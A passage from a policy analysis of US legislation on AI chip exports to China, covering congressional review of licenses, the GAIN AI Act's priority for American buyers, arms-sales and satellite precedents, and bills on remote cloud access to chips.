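If the committees received the file on June 1, 2027, BIS could issue the license on July 1. The sale would go ahead if Congress did nothing.

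Under Mast's June amendment, Congress could block the license by enacting a joint resolution before July 1. Once both chambers pass the resolution, the president can sign it, let it become law without his signature, or veto it, in which case Congress would have to override him. He has ten days to decide, not counting Sundays. If Congress sent him the resolution on Monday, June 14, he could wait until Friday, June 25, to veto it. Two-thirds of each chamber would then have to vote to override the veto by June 30, with a weekend in between. Even this schedule gives Congress less than two weeks to study the file and pass the resolution in both chambers.

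Congress could still pass a law against the sale after the deadline, as it can now, but the exporter might already have shipped the chips.

Congress is usually away in August, so S. 4456 and the June amendment extend the wait to 60 days for files that arrive from July 10 to September 7. BIS could avoid the extension by submitting a file on July 9 and issuing the license on August 8. In what looks like a drafting error, the June amendment extends the wait for BIS but still gives Congress only 30 days to enact a resolution. If a file arrived on July 12, 2027, BIS could not issue the license before September 10, but a resolution would have to become law before August 11. Congress could still negotiate during the extra month, but it could no longer disapprove the license.

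### Which versions give Congress a fast vote

Resolutions seldom reach the floor of either chamber within a month unless special rules force a vote. H.R. 6875 used such rules, taken from the arms-sales law. In the Senate, supporters could move to take a resolution away from a committee that had not acted on it within ten days. The rules also limited floor debate to ten hours, so opponents could not filibuster and a simple majority could pass the resolution. The House provision was weaker because it gave a resolution priority on the floor only after the committee had reported it, which let the committee block the resolution by not acting.

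According to Khawam, the text that the House committee approved in January 2026 kept the resolution and added the longer summer wait. Mast's June amendment also kept the resolution but had no fast-track rules for either chamber. S. 4456 has neither a resolution nor fast-track rules.

| Law or bill | Wait before approval | Disapproval resolution | Fast-track rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms Export Control Act | 30 days; 15 for NATO members and some other allies | Yes | Yes |
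| H.R. 6875 as introduced, December 2025 | 30 days | Yes | Yes, but in the House only after committee approval |
| S. 4456, April 2026 | 30 days; 60 in summer | No | No |
| Mast's defense bill amendment, June 2026 | 30 days; 60 in summer | Yes, within 30 days all year | No |

Without fast-track rules, supporters of a resolution need the majority leader to give it floor time and usually need 60 senators to end debate. A provision that only mentions a resolution therefore adds little to S. 4456, because Congress can already pass a law against any export. Fast-track rules would let a minority of senators force a recorded vote, even one they expected to lose, and the prospect of that vote could make a president more cautious.

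Faisal reported on December 4, 2026 that the version in the final defense bill would give Congress 30 days to block licenses for chips below the Blackwell level. That description fits Mast's approach better than the Senate bill's. The usefulness of this power would depend on whether the final text also has rules for bringing a resolution to a vote.

The public would see less of the process than it does with arms sales. Khawam considers publicity one of the main benefits of the arms-sales law because formal notices let journalists and advocacy groups debate a sale before it happens. None of the chip bills requires BIS to publish its file, and ECRA restricts what committees may disclose from confidential license applications. Mast's June amendment would allow a resolution to reveal only the quantity, the technical specifications and the buyer. With those details, the public could debate whether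 a company should get the chips, but the evidence behind the certifications could stay private.

### How the review of arms sales works

Most of the negotiation over an arms sale happens before the formal notice. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, explains that the department first notifies the committees informally and in confidence. This stage typically lasts 20 to 40 days, depending on the weapon and the destination. Committee staff request classified briefings, ask why the buyer needs the weapon and raise objections. The chair or the senior minority member of a committee can place a hold on the sale. No statute makes a hold binding, but the department's inspector general found in 2020 that officials generally did not send the formal notice during a hold.

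Both branches gain from the custom. The administration avoids a public dispute that could embarrass a friendly government and gives Congress less reason to write stricter laws. Members can get changes to a sale without organizing a floor vote. But the custom lasts only as long as an administration keeps to it. In 2019 the first Trump administration declared an emergency and bypassed congressional review of sales to Saudi Arabia. In February 2025 the second Trump administration sent formal notice of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite a committee hold.

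Members have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval under the arms-sales process, and none has blocked a sale. Congress came closest in 1986, when both chambers voted against a sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia. President Ronald Reagan removed the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the package and vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against the emergency sales, President Trump vetoed them, and the Senate again failed to override the vetoes.

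Supporters of the chip bill reasonably answer that a count of blocked sales misses the sales that presidents never proposed. An administration that expects to lose a vote can withdraw or change a sale first, so the failed resolutions come from cases in which it expected to win. The Stinger missiles are a clear example of a change made under pressure, and the inspector general's finding suggests that holds regularly cause delay. The number of sales the process has prevented is much harder to determine, because the discussions are confidential and officials have other reasons to drop a sale.

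Khawam doubts that the same custom would develop for chips, because the bill is meant to constrain an administration that opposes the policy behind it. The buyers would also be different. Unless the president has promised the sale to Beijing, a public fight over chips for a Shanghai cloud company does less diplomatic damage than one over weapons for Saudi Arabia, which can harm an alliance. If BIS sent formal notices without earlier consultation, committees would have a month to judge a complicated file. Khawam thinks they would then have to let through sales they had not properly examined or oppose them on incomplete information.

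The arms-sales record suggests that congressional review of chip export licenses would have a modest effect. Notifying Congress of an arms sale can delay or shrink it when an administration wants the committees' cooperation, but it has not stopped a president determined to go ahead.

### Whether Congress has the power

David Sacks, the White House AI czar when the bill reached the House committee, shared a post that called the bill an assault on presidential authority and replied, "Correct." The legal objection is that the Constitution makes the president commander in chief and puts him in charge of diplomacy. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), the Supreme Court called the president the nation's "sole organ" in foreign relations. If chip sales are part of a negotiation with China, a congressional review could interfere with talks that only the president can lead.

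The Constitution, however, gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations, and a chip export is commerce. *Curtiss-Wright* concerned an arms embargo that the president had imposed with Congress's authorization, so the Court did not have to decide who prevails when the two disagree. The Court later came closer to that question in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), when it stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in an influential concurrence that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. To defy a law on chip licenses, a president would have to show that the Constitution gives him sole control of such exports, which is hard to reconcile with Congress's power over foreign commerce.

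Congress also has to follow the correct procedure when it uses its power. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court considered a law that let either chamber cancel the attorney general's decision to suspend a deportation. The House had used it against Jagdish Rai Chadha, whose student visa had expired. The Court held that such a vote changes people's legal rights and is therefore an act of lawmaking, so both chambers must pass the measure and send it to the president for signature or veto.

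The decision undermined the original arms-sales law, which let Congress block a sale with a concurrent resolution, a measure that both chambers pass but the president does not sign. In 1986 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which goes through the same steps as any other law. The disapproval resolutions in H.R. 6875 and Mast's June amendment are joint resolutions, so they meet the *Chadha* requirement.

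Khawam adds that no court has struck down the arms-sales procedure in its present form. That is limited support, because no resolution has ever blocked a sale, so no exporter has had that reason to sue. The better argument is that a joint resolution is a statute. The notice in S. 4456 is safer still, because the Court in *Chadha* distinguished the legislative veto from laws that make officials report to Congress and wait before acting. A bill that gave legal force to a committee chair's hold would probably fail in court, because it would let one member do what the Court had said a whole chamber could not.

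### The satellite precedent

In the 1990s Congress reversed President Bill Clinton's decision to relax export controls on commercial communications satellites, which, like AI chips, have both civilian and military uses. In 1996 Clinton had moved their licensing from the State Department, which controls weapons exports, to the Commerce Department. American companies wanted to launch satellites on cheap Chinese rockets. After some of those rockets failed, engineers from American satellite makers helped investigate the causes, and members of Congress feared that the engineers' advice would also improve Chinese missiles. In the defense bill for fiscal 1999, Congress classified the satellites as defense articles and returned them to State Department control.

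The law took a decision away from the president, even though he regarded the sales as part of his China policy. It is therefore good evidence that Congress can tighten export controls even when the president objects, and Khawam cites it as such. Congress also used the same legislative vehicle that the sponsors of the chip bills are using now.

The satellite law also had drawbacks that critics of the chip bills can cite. It applied to sales to all countries, including allies, and American manufacturers complained that the stricter licensing drove customers away. A European company began to offer satellites without controlled American parts, so its customers could launch them from China. In the defense bill for fiscal 2013, more than 14 years after the first law, Congress let the president return most satellites to Commerce Department control but kept the ban on exports to China.

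The AI OVERWATCH review is narrower because it covers only sales to countries of concern and their companies. An exporter selling H200s to a French company would not have to send Congress anything. The satellite law also changed which department decided and which rules it applied, while the chip review would leave the decision with BIS.

### Too much politics or too little power

Some critics argue that the review would put politicians in charge of licensing and slow trade. A member of Congress who knows little about chips may still want to be seen opposing a sale to China, and companies could lobby committee leaders for or against a competitor's license.

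No version of the bill would let a member of Congress approve a sale that BIS had refused, or block one alone. But if committee holds became customary, four people, the chair and senior minority member of each committee, could delay a license, even though the bill doesn't give them that power. Licensing can also be political without congressional review. Trump himself decided to allow H200 sales after lobbying by Nvidia.

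The delay would be modest for a large order. If BIS approved all of the roughly 100 extra applications a year that it expected under the January 2026 rule, the committees would receive about two files a week, and about eight would be open at any time with a 30-day wait. Existing obstacles held up H200 sales for months after that rule took effect, much longer than the review would. Uncertainty may hurt exporters more than the wait, since a Chinese customer might choose a domestic supplier if a vote in Congress could cancel its order.

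The chip bills would delay small orders unnecessarily. The arms-sales law requires formal notice only above certain dollar values, but the chip bills set no minimum. A license for one server with eight H200s would need the same certifications, intelligence input and waiting period as a license for 20,000 chips. Congress could exempt small orders, but it would have to count related orders together to stop buyers from splitting a large purchase to avoid review.

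Critics call the review too weak because the president could veto a resolution blocking a license. He would have little reason to sign one, since he would already have backed the sale, and if every senator votes, 34 would be enough to uphold his veto. Read strictly, the certifications would restrict him more than the resolution would, but his own officials would decide how strictly to read them.

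Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a bill in August 2025 that avoids the veto problem. According to Congress.wiki, it would block exports of advanced AI chips to China unless the Commerce Department approved a shipment after a security review and Congress then passed a joint resolution allowing it, with narrow exceptions for cases such as humanitarian uses and US embassies. If Congress did nothing, the sale would be blocked, whereas under the AI OVERWATCH Act it would go ahead. The president could not use a veto to preserve a license, because the sale would still need Congress's approval.

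This design would also be constitutional, since each permission would be an ordinary law, but it would make licensing far more political. Congress often enacts fewer than 200 laws a year on all subjects, and it would need about 100 more to allow every sale in BIS's expected caseload. Few members would spend floor time on a sale of chips to China, so the requirement would in practice be a ban with rare exceptions.

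## Giving US buyers priority over buyers in China

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act would give US customers the chance to buy advanced AI chips before sellers could export them to China. A company applying for an export license would have to certify that US buyers had a chance to buy the chips, that no US orders were waiting, and that foreign buyers were not getting better prices or terms. BIS would have to deny any application without that certification. The bill does not ban any chip outright or give Congress a role in licensing, so its effect would depend on how much US buyers wanted the chips.

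### Which countries the bill covers

The first Senate draft was much broader than the later bills. In early September 2025, Senator Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chairs the Armed Services Committee, included it in his proposed changes to the fiscal 2026 defense bill. It would have required chipmakers to offer their products to US buyers before selling them to any foreign country, even an ally, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025).

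*GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), printed in the Congressional Record, is a version that Senators Banks and Warren submitted on September 2. It required a license for exports to every country outside three official groups, which include most US allies. Sellers had to put US buyers first only when selling to countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, such as China, and to countries of concern, meaning those that the director of national intelligence judged were hosting or intended to host a military or intelligence facility linked to an embargoed country. Djibouti, where China has a naval base, would probably have qualified. The case of the United Arab Emirates, a large buyer of American AI chips, was less clear, because US officials suspected in 2021 that China was building a military facility at an Emirati port.

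The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, objected to the number of countries covered. Its president, Neuffer (2025), told congressional leaders that the proposal would extend controls to more than 140 additional countries.

The Senate passed its defense bill, which included the GAIN AI Act, by 77 votes to 20 on October 9, 2025. Baker McKenzie's *US Senate Passes Defense Policy Bill with Biotechnology, Export Control, Foreign Investment* describes this version of the act as applying to sales to organizations from countries of concern. Representative John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, introduced a separate House bill, H.R. 5885, on October 31. Banks introduced its Senate counterpart, S. 3150, on November 6. MeriTalk reports that the Senate counterpart had the same provisions as the defense bill amendment.

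Both later bills require a license only for sales to organizations that are located or headquartered in a country of concern, or whose ultimate parent company is. About two dozen countries qualify, including China (with Hong Kong and Macau). A chipmaker could therefore sell to a German or Japanese company without giving American buyers priority.

### What a seller would have to certify

The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), the text of S. 3150, sets out these conditions:

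- The seller has published a notice offering the chips to US buyers and given them at least 15 business days to respond. It has given preference to any US buyer who asked for some or all of the chips and took material steps to complete the purchase within another 15 business days.
- The seller has no backlog of US requests for the same chip, or for a comparable one that relies on a substantially similar production process, infrastructure or supply.
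- The seller cannot reasonably foresee that the export will cause such a backlog in the next 12 months, or reduce critical production capacity for US buyers.
- The seller is not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms than it gives US buyers.

The first condition is a right of first refusal, which lets one party buy something that the seller was about to sell to another. The price condition covers all foreign buyers, not just those in China. If a chipmaker gave a French laboratory a discount that it refused to American universities, it could not truthfully certify an application to sell the same chip in Shanghai.

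Mondaq's summary of the version the Senate passed lists another condition, that foreign buyers may not use the chips to compete with US companies outside the buyers' home markets. Tom's Hardware found a similar condition in Wicker's draft. S. 3150 does not contain it. A seller could hardly have vouched for a buyer's compliance, since a Chinese cloud company can serve customers in Brazil or Indonesia from a data center in China.

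The sponsors also changed the bill in ways that address several industry complaints. Neuffer had warned that any American could halt an export indefinitely just by expressing interest in the chips, and that regulators might treat the months a factory normally needs to make a chip as a backlog.

| Neuffer's objection | Banks and Warren's text, September 2025 | S. 3150, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
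| Any sign of interest could stop a sale | Sellers must prefer US buyers who request the chips | The US buyer must also take material steps within 15 business days |
| Normal production time could count as a backlog | No definition of a backlog | Only documented requests that miss standard lead times count |
| Sellers would have to reveal business secrets | The notice must state price and quantity | No duty to publish prices, customers, contract terms or delivery dates |
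| The controls would cover gaming chips | No exclusion for them | Only chips designed or marketed for data centers |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), Moolenaar's bill, makes most of the same changes but does not protect business secrets. It is clearer on price, because American buyers would have to accept the terms the seller was offering, while S. 3150 leaves open whether they could claim chips for less than the Chinese buyer had agreed to pay.

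### The chips and companies it exempts

Both bills use the same performance thresholds as S. 4456, the Senate's AI OVERWATCH Act, uses for covered chips, so they cover the H20, the H200 and Blackwell chips. BIS could add new technical tests after 36 months under the Senate bill or 24 months under the House bill, but neither bill expressly lets it relax the existing ones. Outdated thresholds would do less harm under these bills than under a ban, because a seller could still export an obsolete chip that no US buyer wanted, as long as making it did not delay US orders.

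Both bills would also loosen the rules for some American companies. A "trusted United States person" could send chips to its own data centers abroad, except in countries of concern, without the licenses that two BIS regulations require. The company would have to meet security standards, submit to audits or attest to its compliance, and keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. Investors from countries of concern could own no more than 10% of the company. Large cloud companies would benefit most, since they build data centers around the world and own the chips inside them.

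### A chipmaker with a Chinese order

Suppose a chipmaker can make 100,000 data center chips a quarter, and buyers normally wait six months for delivery. On January 1, a Chinese company offers to buy 20,000 chips for delivery by the end of June. Assume that BIS would approve the sale under its other rules, and that without the GAIN AI Act the chipmaker would fill the order on time.

In the first case, US customers hold purchase orders for 250,000 chips due by the end of June. The factory can make only 200,000 by then, so 50,000 will be late even if the company exports nothing. The company therefore cannot certify that it has no backlog, so BIS has to deny the license and all 200,000 chips go to US customers.

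In the second case, US buyers order 180,000 chips, which leaves exactly enough for the Chinese buyer. The chipmaker publishes its notice, and an American startup asks for 5,000 chips and pays a deposit. The other 15,000 can go to China if BIS approves.

| | Supply is short | Supply is sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made by the end of June | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| US orders due by then | 250,000 | 180,000 |
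| Without the bill | 180,000 to the US, 20,000 to China | 180,000 to the US, 20,000 to China |
| With the bill | 200,000 to the US, none to China | 185,000 to the US, 15,000 to China |

During the shortage, the bill cuts the number of chips that reach US buyers late from 70,000 to 50,000. When supply is sufficient, its main effect is delay, because the two response periods can take 30 business days, or six weeks, and the seller cannot submit a complete application until both end.

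A backlog of any size would block the license. A single overdue US order for eight chips would block the license for all 20,000, although the chipmaker could fix this by filling that order first. A backlog of 50,000 chips may never clear if new orders keep arriving, and the bill would then in effect ban the exports.

The definition of a backlog could also weaken the bill during a shortage, when it matters most. An order counts as backlog only if the seller misses "commercially standard" lead times, which grow when chips are scarce. In the first case, the chipmaker would finish the 50,000 late chips by mid-August. If BIS accepted nine months as the new standard, those chips would no longer be late, and the company could certify that it had no backlog. Customers would then rely mostly on the right of first refusal, which would let those waiting until August claim the 20,000 chips due in June.

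### The case for serving Americans first

Supporters claim that chips are scarce, so each one sold to a rival is one that an American company goes without. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compared AI chips to a jet engine for American industry and argued that chips sold abroad cannot speed up research at home (quoted in MacKenzie, *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*). Moolenaar made the same argument in the findings of his first text, which he offered as an amendment to the House defense bill. The findings stated that Americans were waiting many months for chips while production for embargoed countries took up factory capacity that could have served them.

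Banks presented the bill as part of Trump's "America first" politics. In Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025), he describes it as a simple rule against exporting chips to adversaries while American customers are waiting. Warren emphasized the startups and small businesses that she said were waiting behind Chinese technology giants. The proposal could unite a conservative Republican and a progressive Democrat partly because they need not agree on how dangerous the chips are. A senator who thought the H20 posed little military risk could still want American customers to have it first.

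The bill would do less for startups than Warren suggested. Both S. 3150 and H.R. 5885 bar officials from choosing among American buyers, so Microsoft could buy every chip that would otherwise have gone to a Chinese company. American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context* argues that small companies lack chips largely because they cannot afford them, and that most advanced chips go to a few giant cloud companies. Startups might still benefit indirectly if the cloud companies had more computing power to rent out.

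Microsoft backed the bill, according to Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). No leading AI developer had published a formal position when Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* appeared, before the Senate vote. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested that they stayed silent because they feared Nvidia would move them to the back of the line. His explanation is plausible but hard to test, and his group was campaigning for the bill. Microsoft's support is weak evidence of a shortage, because the bill's exemption for trusted companies would have made it easier for Microsoft to build abroad.

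### Whether a right of first refusal drives buyers away

Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argues that the right of first refusal would damage the market even when no American buyer used it. A Chinese company would offer less or turn to another supplier because it could negotiate a purchase and then lose the chips to an American buyer at the last moment. Foreign chipmakers would learn of US chipmakers' pending sales from the public notices and could use this in their own negotiations. A US company could avoid the notices only by leaving the Chinese market.

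The argument that giving some buyers priority discourages others is strongest for goods that are expensive to evaluate. A company may spend heavily on inspections before bidding on an office building, and it will hesitate if someone else can then take the deal. AI chips have published specifications, so a Chinese buyer would lose less money on research, but it would lose time. A company that needs chips by June cannot easily wait until spring to learn whether it will get them, and it might instead order from Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier.

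How much the right of first refusal would cost Nvidia depends on how supply compares with American demand. When American customers want every chip, Nvidia loses little if a Chinese buyer leaves, because it can sell the same chips at home. When supply is ample, it may lose the Chinese buyer and find no American one to replace it. The rule would therefore cost Nvidia the most when chips are plentiful, which is also when American buyers would benefit least from having priority. Congress could reduce that cost by suspending the notice requirement whenever sellers had plenty of stock, but neither bill does so.

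The disclosure problem is smaller than Brookings suggests, at least under S. 3150. A competitor would learn that chips which might otherwise go to a country of concern were available, but not the customer or the price. The objection that BIS could second-guess a seller's forecasts is more serious. AI chip production depends on outside factories and suppliers, so a company might honestly predict no shortage in March and face one in October. Officials could then conclude in hindsight that the company should have foreseen the shortage.

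Critics also see the bill as industrial policy labeled as national security. Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (2025) calls it a price control in practice. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*, by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell, likens it to the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world had the Trump administration not rescinded it in 2025. The comparison fits Wicker's draft much better than the two later bills, which don't apply to most of the world. The charge of protectionism is largely correct, since the bill would ration chips according to American demand, regardless of how the buyer planned to use them. Its sponsors would answer that American leadership in AI is itself a security interest.

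Howell adds that licensing paperwork could slow deliveries to American customers as well as foreign ones. Any delay to American customers seems unlikely to be large, because domestic sales need no export license. American Action Forum cites estimates that foreign chipmakers could gain tens of billions of dollars in sales if US companies retreated from international markets. Those estimates fit a broad withdrawal better than a limit on about two dozen countries. China accounted for 13% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024.

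### Whether American buyers faced a shortage

Nvidia responded that the bill would solve a problem that did not exist. Its spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that sales abroad "do not deprive U.S. customers of anything." Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, similarly said in July 2025 that the United States had more than enough chips for its plans over the next couple of years.

In late 2024, customers had booked Nvidia's Blackwell chips about 12 months ahead, according to MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told investors in August 2025 that "everything's sold out." Nvidia later said he meant that cloud companies had no idle chips to rent out, not that Nvidia couldn't fill new orders. The technology analyst Paul Triolo, whom Transformer cites, draws the same distinction and thinks long waits may be normal for such complex products.

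The two markets are distinct but connected. When cloud companies can rent out every chip they own, they have a strong reason to order more. A year-long wait may be normal for Nvidia's customers, but it can still leave a startup without computing power in the meantime.

On October 29, 2025, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told investors that the company had been short of space and power rather than chips. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the next day that power might be the bottleneck, though he thought chips could become the bottleneck at some point. A company that lacks the space or power to run more chips has no use for a right of first refusal to buy them. These remarks are the critics' best evidence because they come from large buyers, who had nothing to gain from denying a shortage.

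By then, supplies of parts for AI chips were getting tight. SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader in high-bandwidth memory, told investors in October 2025 that it had already sold its entire memory output for 2026. Micron, its American competitor, announced in December that it had agreed on prices and volumes for all its 2026 high-bandwidth memory. Chipmakers often sign contracts far in advance, so these sales alone do not prove a shortage, but Micron also acknowledged that it could meet only part of the demand from several important customers.

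TSMC makes the processors and does much of the advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors on January 15, 2026 that AI capacity was very tight and that customers considered chips from TSMC a bigger bottleneck than electricity. BIS's January 2026 rule took effect the same day.

On balance, AI chips were scarce in late 2024 and again by early 2026. The evidence for the fall of 2025 is mixed, because the biggest American buyers were limited by electricity while many smaller ones struggled to find any computing capacity. Kratsios's forecast of ample supply for a couple of years looked wrong within six months. However, these statements include no example of Nvidia delaying an American order to serve a Chinese customer. To show that exports caused part of the shortage, supporters also have to show that the exported chips came from the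 same limited supply as the chips American buyers wanted.

### Whether a chip for China uses American capacity

The dispute began with the H20, which few American companies wanted because they could buy faster chips. Nvidia said that selling it did not affect the supply of its other products. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI safeguards, told Transformer that this made little sense. He argued that the chips have the same components and come from the same factories, so Nvidia could make more Blackwells instead. Gregory Allen, Howell's colleague at CSIS, argues that customers elsewhere would have bought every chip that export controls kept from China.

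Nvidia was right about chips it had already made, because selling them to China could not reduce the number that TSMC made for Americans. The company had a large stock of H20s when the government halted exports in April 2025, and it recorded a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments. But Reuters reported in July 2025 that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 more H20s from TSMC after the government agreed to allow sales again, and making those chips required wafers, packaging and memory.

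The H200 and the B200 show how much one product can displace another. Both use processor dies of about 800 square millimeters from closely related TSMC processes, and both use the same generation of high-bandwidth memory. An H200 has one die and six stacks of memory, while a B200 has two dies and eight stacks. If a chipmaker gave up 20,000 H200s for China, the same resources could produce this many B200s:

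If processor dies are the limit: 20,000 × 1 ÷ 2 = 10,000

If memory is the limit: 20,000 × 6 ÷ 8 = 15,000

Even the lower figure would give American buyers slightly more computing power than China would have received. Ten thousand B200s have a combined TPP of 360 million, and 20,000 H200s have about 317 million. The calculation assumes that TSMC can switch its lines without much delay. But the two chips use different versions of TSMC's packaging technology, so switching takes planning, and some capacity may sit idle in the meantime.

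The overlap also shrinks as products age. Nvidia's Rubin chips, the successors to Blackwell, use a newer TSMC process and a newer type of memory. An H200 made in late 2026 might use a production line that Rubin does not, although memory companies can shift some factory space between generations. The B30A, which Nvidia was developing for China in 2025, would have competed much more directly with Nvidia's best products for US buyers, because it used the same Blackwell silicon.

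S. 3150 addresses this problem by comparing chips that share a production process, infrastructure or supply. A backlog of B200 orders could block H200 exports even if no US buyer wanted an H200. The backlog test in H.R. 5885 refers only to a "comparable" chip. Nvidia could argue that a much slower chip is not comparable, although the bill also has a separate test for production lines.

### How much of the idea survived

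The White House opposed the GAIN AI Act. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that David Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop it, and that the administration feared it would interfere with recent deals to sell chips to China. Congress left the act out of the final defense bill in December 2025. Within weeks, however, BIS issued its own rule for the H200, which made sufficient US supply a condition of case-by-case review.

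The January 2026 rule is stricter than S. 3150 in one respect, because its condition that exports may not delay US orders makes no allowance for lead times that have grown during a shortage. Its condition on factory capacity directly covers the choice between H200s and B200s. But the rule does not require sellers to offer the chips to Americans first or to match the price that foreign buyers pay.

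The rule's 50% cap on exports to China is a poor substitute for those protections. The cap depends on past US deliveries rather than current supply, so only the certification about US orders would stop a chipmaker with large past US sales from exporting the 20,000 chips in the example during the shortage.

The AI OVERWATCH Act (S. 4456) would require BIS, rather than the seller, to certify that a sale would not harm American buyers' access to the same chips or to major components such as high-bandwidth memory. The milder version for the Senate's fiscal 2027 defense bill keeps a similar test.

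| | GAIN AI Act (S. 3150) | January 2026 rule | AI OVERWATCH Act (S. 4456) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public offer to US buyers first | Yes | No | No |
| Protection for US orders | No backlog beyond standard lead times | No delay to existing or new orders | No harm to US buyers' access |
| Protection for shared production | Yes | Yes | Yes, for major components |
| Equal prices and terms | Yes | No | No |
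| Who certifies | Seller | Seller | BIS |
| Without the certification | BIS must deny the license | Presumption of denial | BIS cannot approve the license |
| Who can remove the requirement | Congress | BIS | Congress |

The idea that exports should not leave American customers waiting has therefore survived, but the right of first refusal and the price condition have not. Losing the right of first refusal matters because the public notice would have revealed demand that BIS and the seller could not otherwise see. For example, a startup that had given up looking for chips would not be in anyone's order book but might have responded to an offer.

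Changing who certifies has advantages and drawbacks. A seller knows its own orders and production plans and could face penalties for lying, but it also profits from the sale. BIS has no direct financial interest in the sale and could compare information from several companies, but it would still depend on those companies for the figures. An administration that had promised chips to China would also have a reason to find supply sufficient.

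## Extending export controls to rented cloud computing

A Chinese company that cannot buy a Blackwell chip can rent one in a foreign data center and use it over the internet. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of that chip to Chinese companies but leave most rentals legal. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licenses for rentals but would not itself ban any, so its effect would depend on the rules BIS wrote afterward. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule on overseas data centers that closes part of the gap without new legislation.

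### Why BIS does not treat a rental as an export

A customer who rents an AI chip sends data and instructions to a data center and downloads the results, while the chip stays where it is. US export rules mainly cover the movement of goods, software and technology, and their definition of an export predates cloud computing.

Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) traces BIS's position to three advisory opinions. In 2009 BIS concluded that a company providing computing power is not an exporter when a customer uses that power to create data and sends the data abroad. In 2011 it added that the provider needs no export license for foreign technicians on its staff who can see customers' controlled data. In 2014 it decided that software is not exported to customers who run it on a remote server without downloading it.

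BIS wrote these opinions for particular cases and did not intend them as a complete set of rules. But when it began restricting AI chips in 2022, it controlled shipments to China and generally left Chinese users free to use the same chips remotely, whether the chips were in the United States or a third country.

Dangerous uses are an exception. BIS warned in 2025 guidance that giving Chinese users access to advanced chips for AI training could require a license if it might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Baker McKenzie. The warning is based on "catch-all" controls, which apply because of what a customer will do with an item. A cloud provider that rents chips to a Chinese shopping website would have little reason to think these controls apply.

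BIS controls chip purchases more strictly than rentals. A Chinese company cannot avoid the license requirement by having a subsidiary in Malaysia buy the chips, because the requirement depends on where the parent company has its headquarters. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance on foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms. A subsidiary that faces limits on buying chips can still rent them from an unrelated owner, and the remote access bills address this gap.

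### What Chinese companies have rented

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding about 80 terabytes of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there. Such servers usually hold eight Nvidia chips each, so 300 would hold about 2,400.

In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips bought by the Indonesian telecom company Indosat. The Financial Times reported the same month that Alibaba and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centers.

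The largest of these arrangements was still a plan when the Journal reported it in March 2026. ByteDance intended to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. A B200 has a TPP of 36,000, and an H200 has 15,832:

H200s with the same processing power = 36,000 × 36,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 82,000

Khawam estimates that the January 2026 rule allows China to buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips. One rental would therefore provide about 9% as much computing power as those chips. The rented chips would also be of a generation that the rule does not allow China to buy.

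These reports show that the practice exists and that some contracts are large. They do not give a total for all rentals, and the US government seems not to have had one either. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS was mapping legal rentals by Chinese AI companies in August 2026, after Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot AI, drew attention to them. Without a total, neither supporters nor opponents can show how much of China's AI progress depends on rented chips.

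### How the bills changed from 2023 to 2025

Representative Jeff Jackson, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced the CLOUD AI Act (H.R. 4683) in July 2023. It would have barred Americans from supporting the remote use of advanced AI chips by organizations in China or Macau. Later bills took a different approach from this ban on a named group of customers.

The *Remote Access Security Act* of 2024 (H.R. 8152) would have added remote access to the activities that the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) lets the president control. Its definition of remote access listed dangerous uses such as training a model that could help people make biological weapons, accessing a quantum computer that could enable cyberattacks, and accessing hacking tools. The House passed the bill in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate.

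Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a successor in April 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), the first text of H.R. 2683, dropped both the examples and the requirement of a serious risk. It also let BIS add "any other form of access" by regulation. The version Lawler tried to attach to the fiscal 2026 defense bill that September restored the risk requirement and removed the open-ended clause. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) has the same definition as the text the House passed in January 2026.

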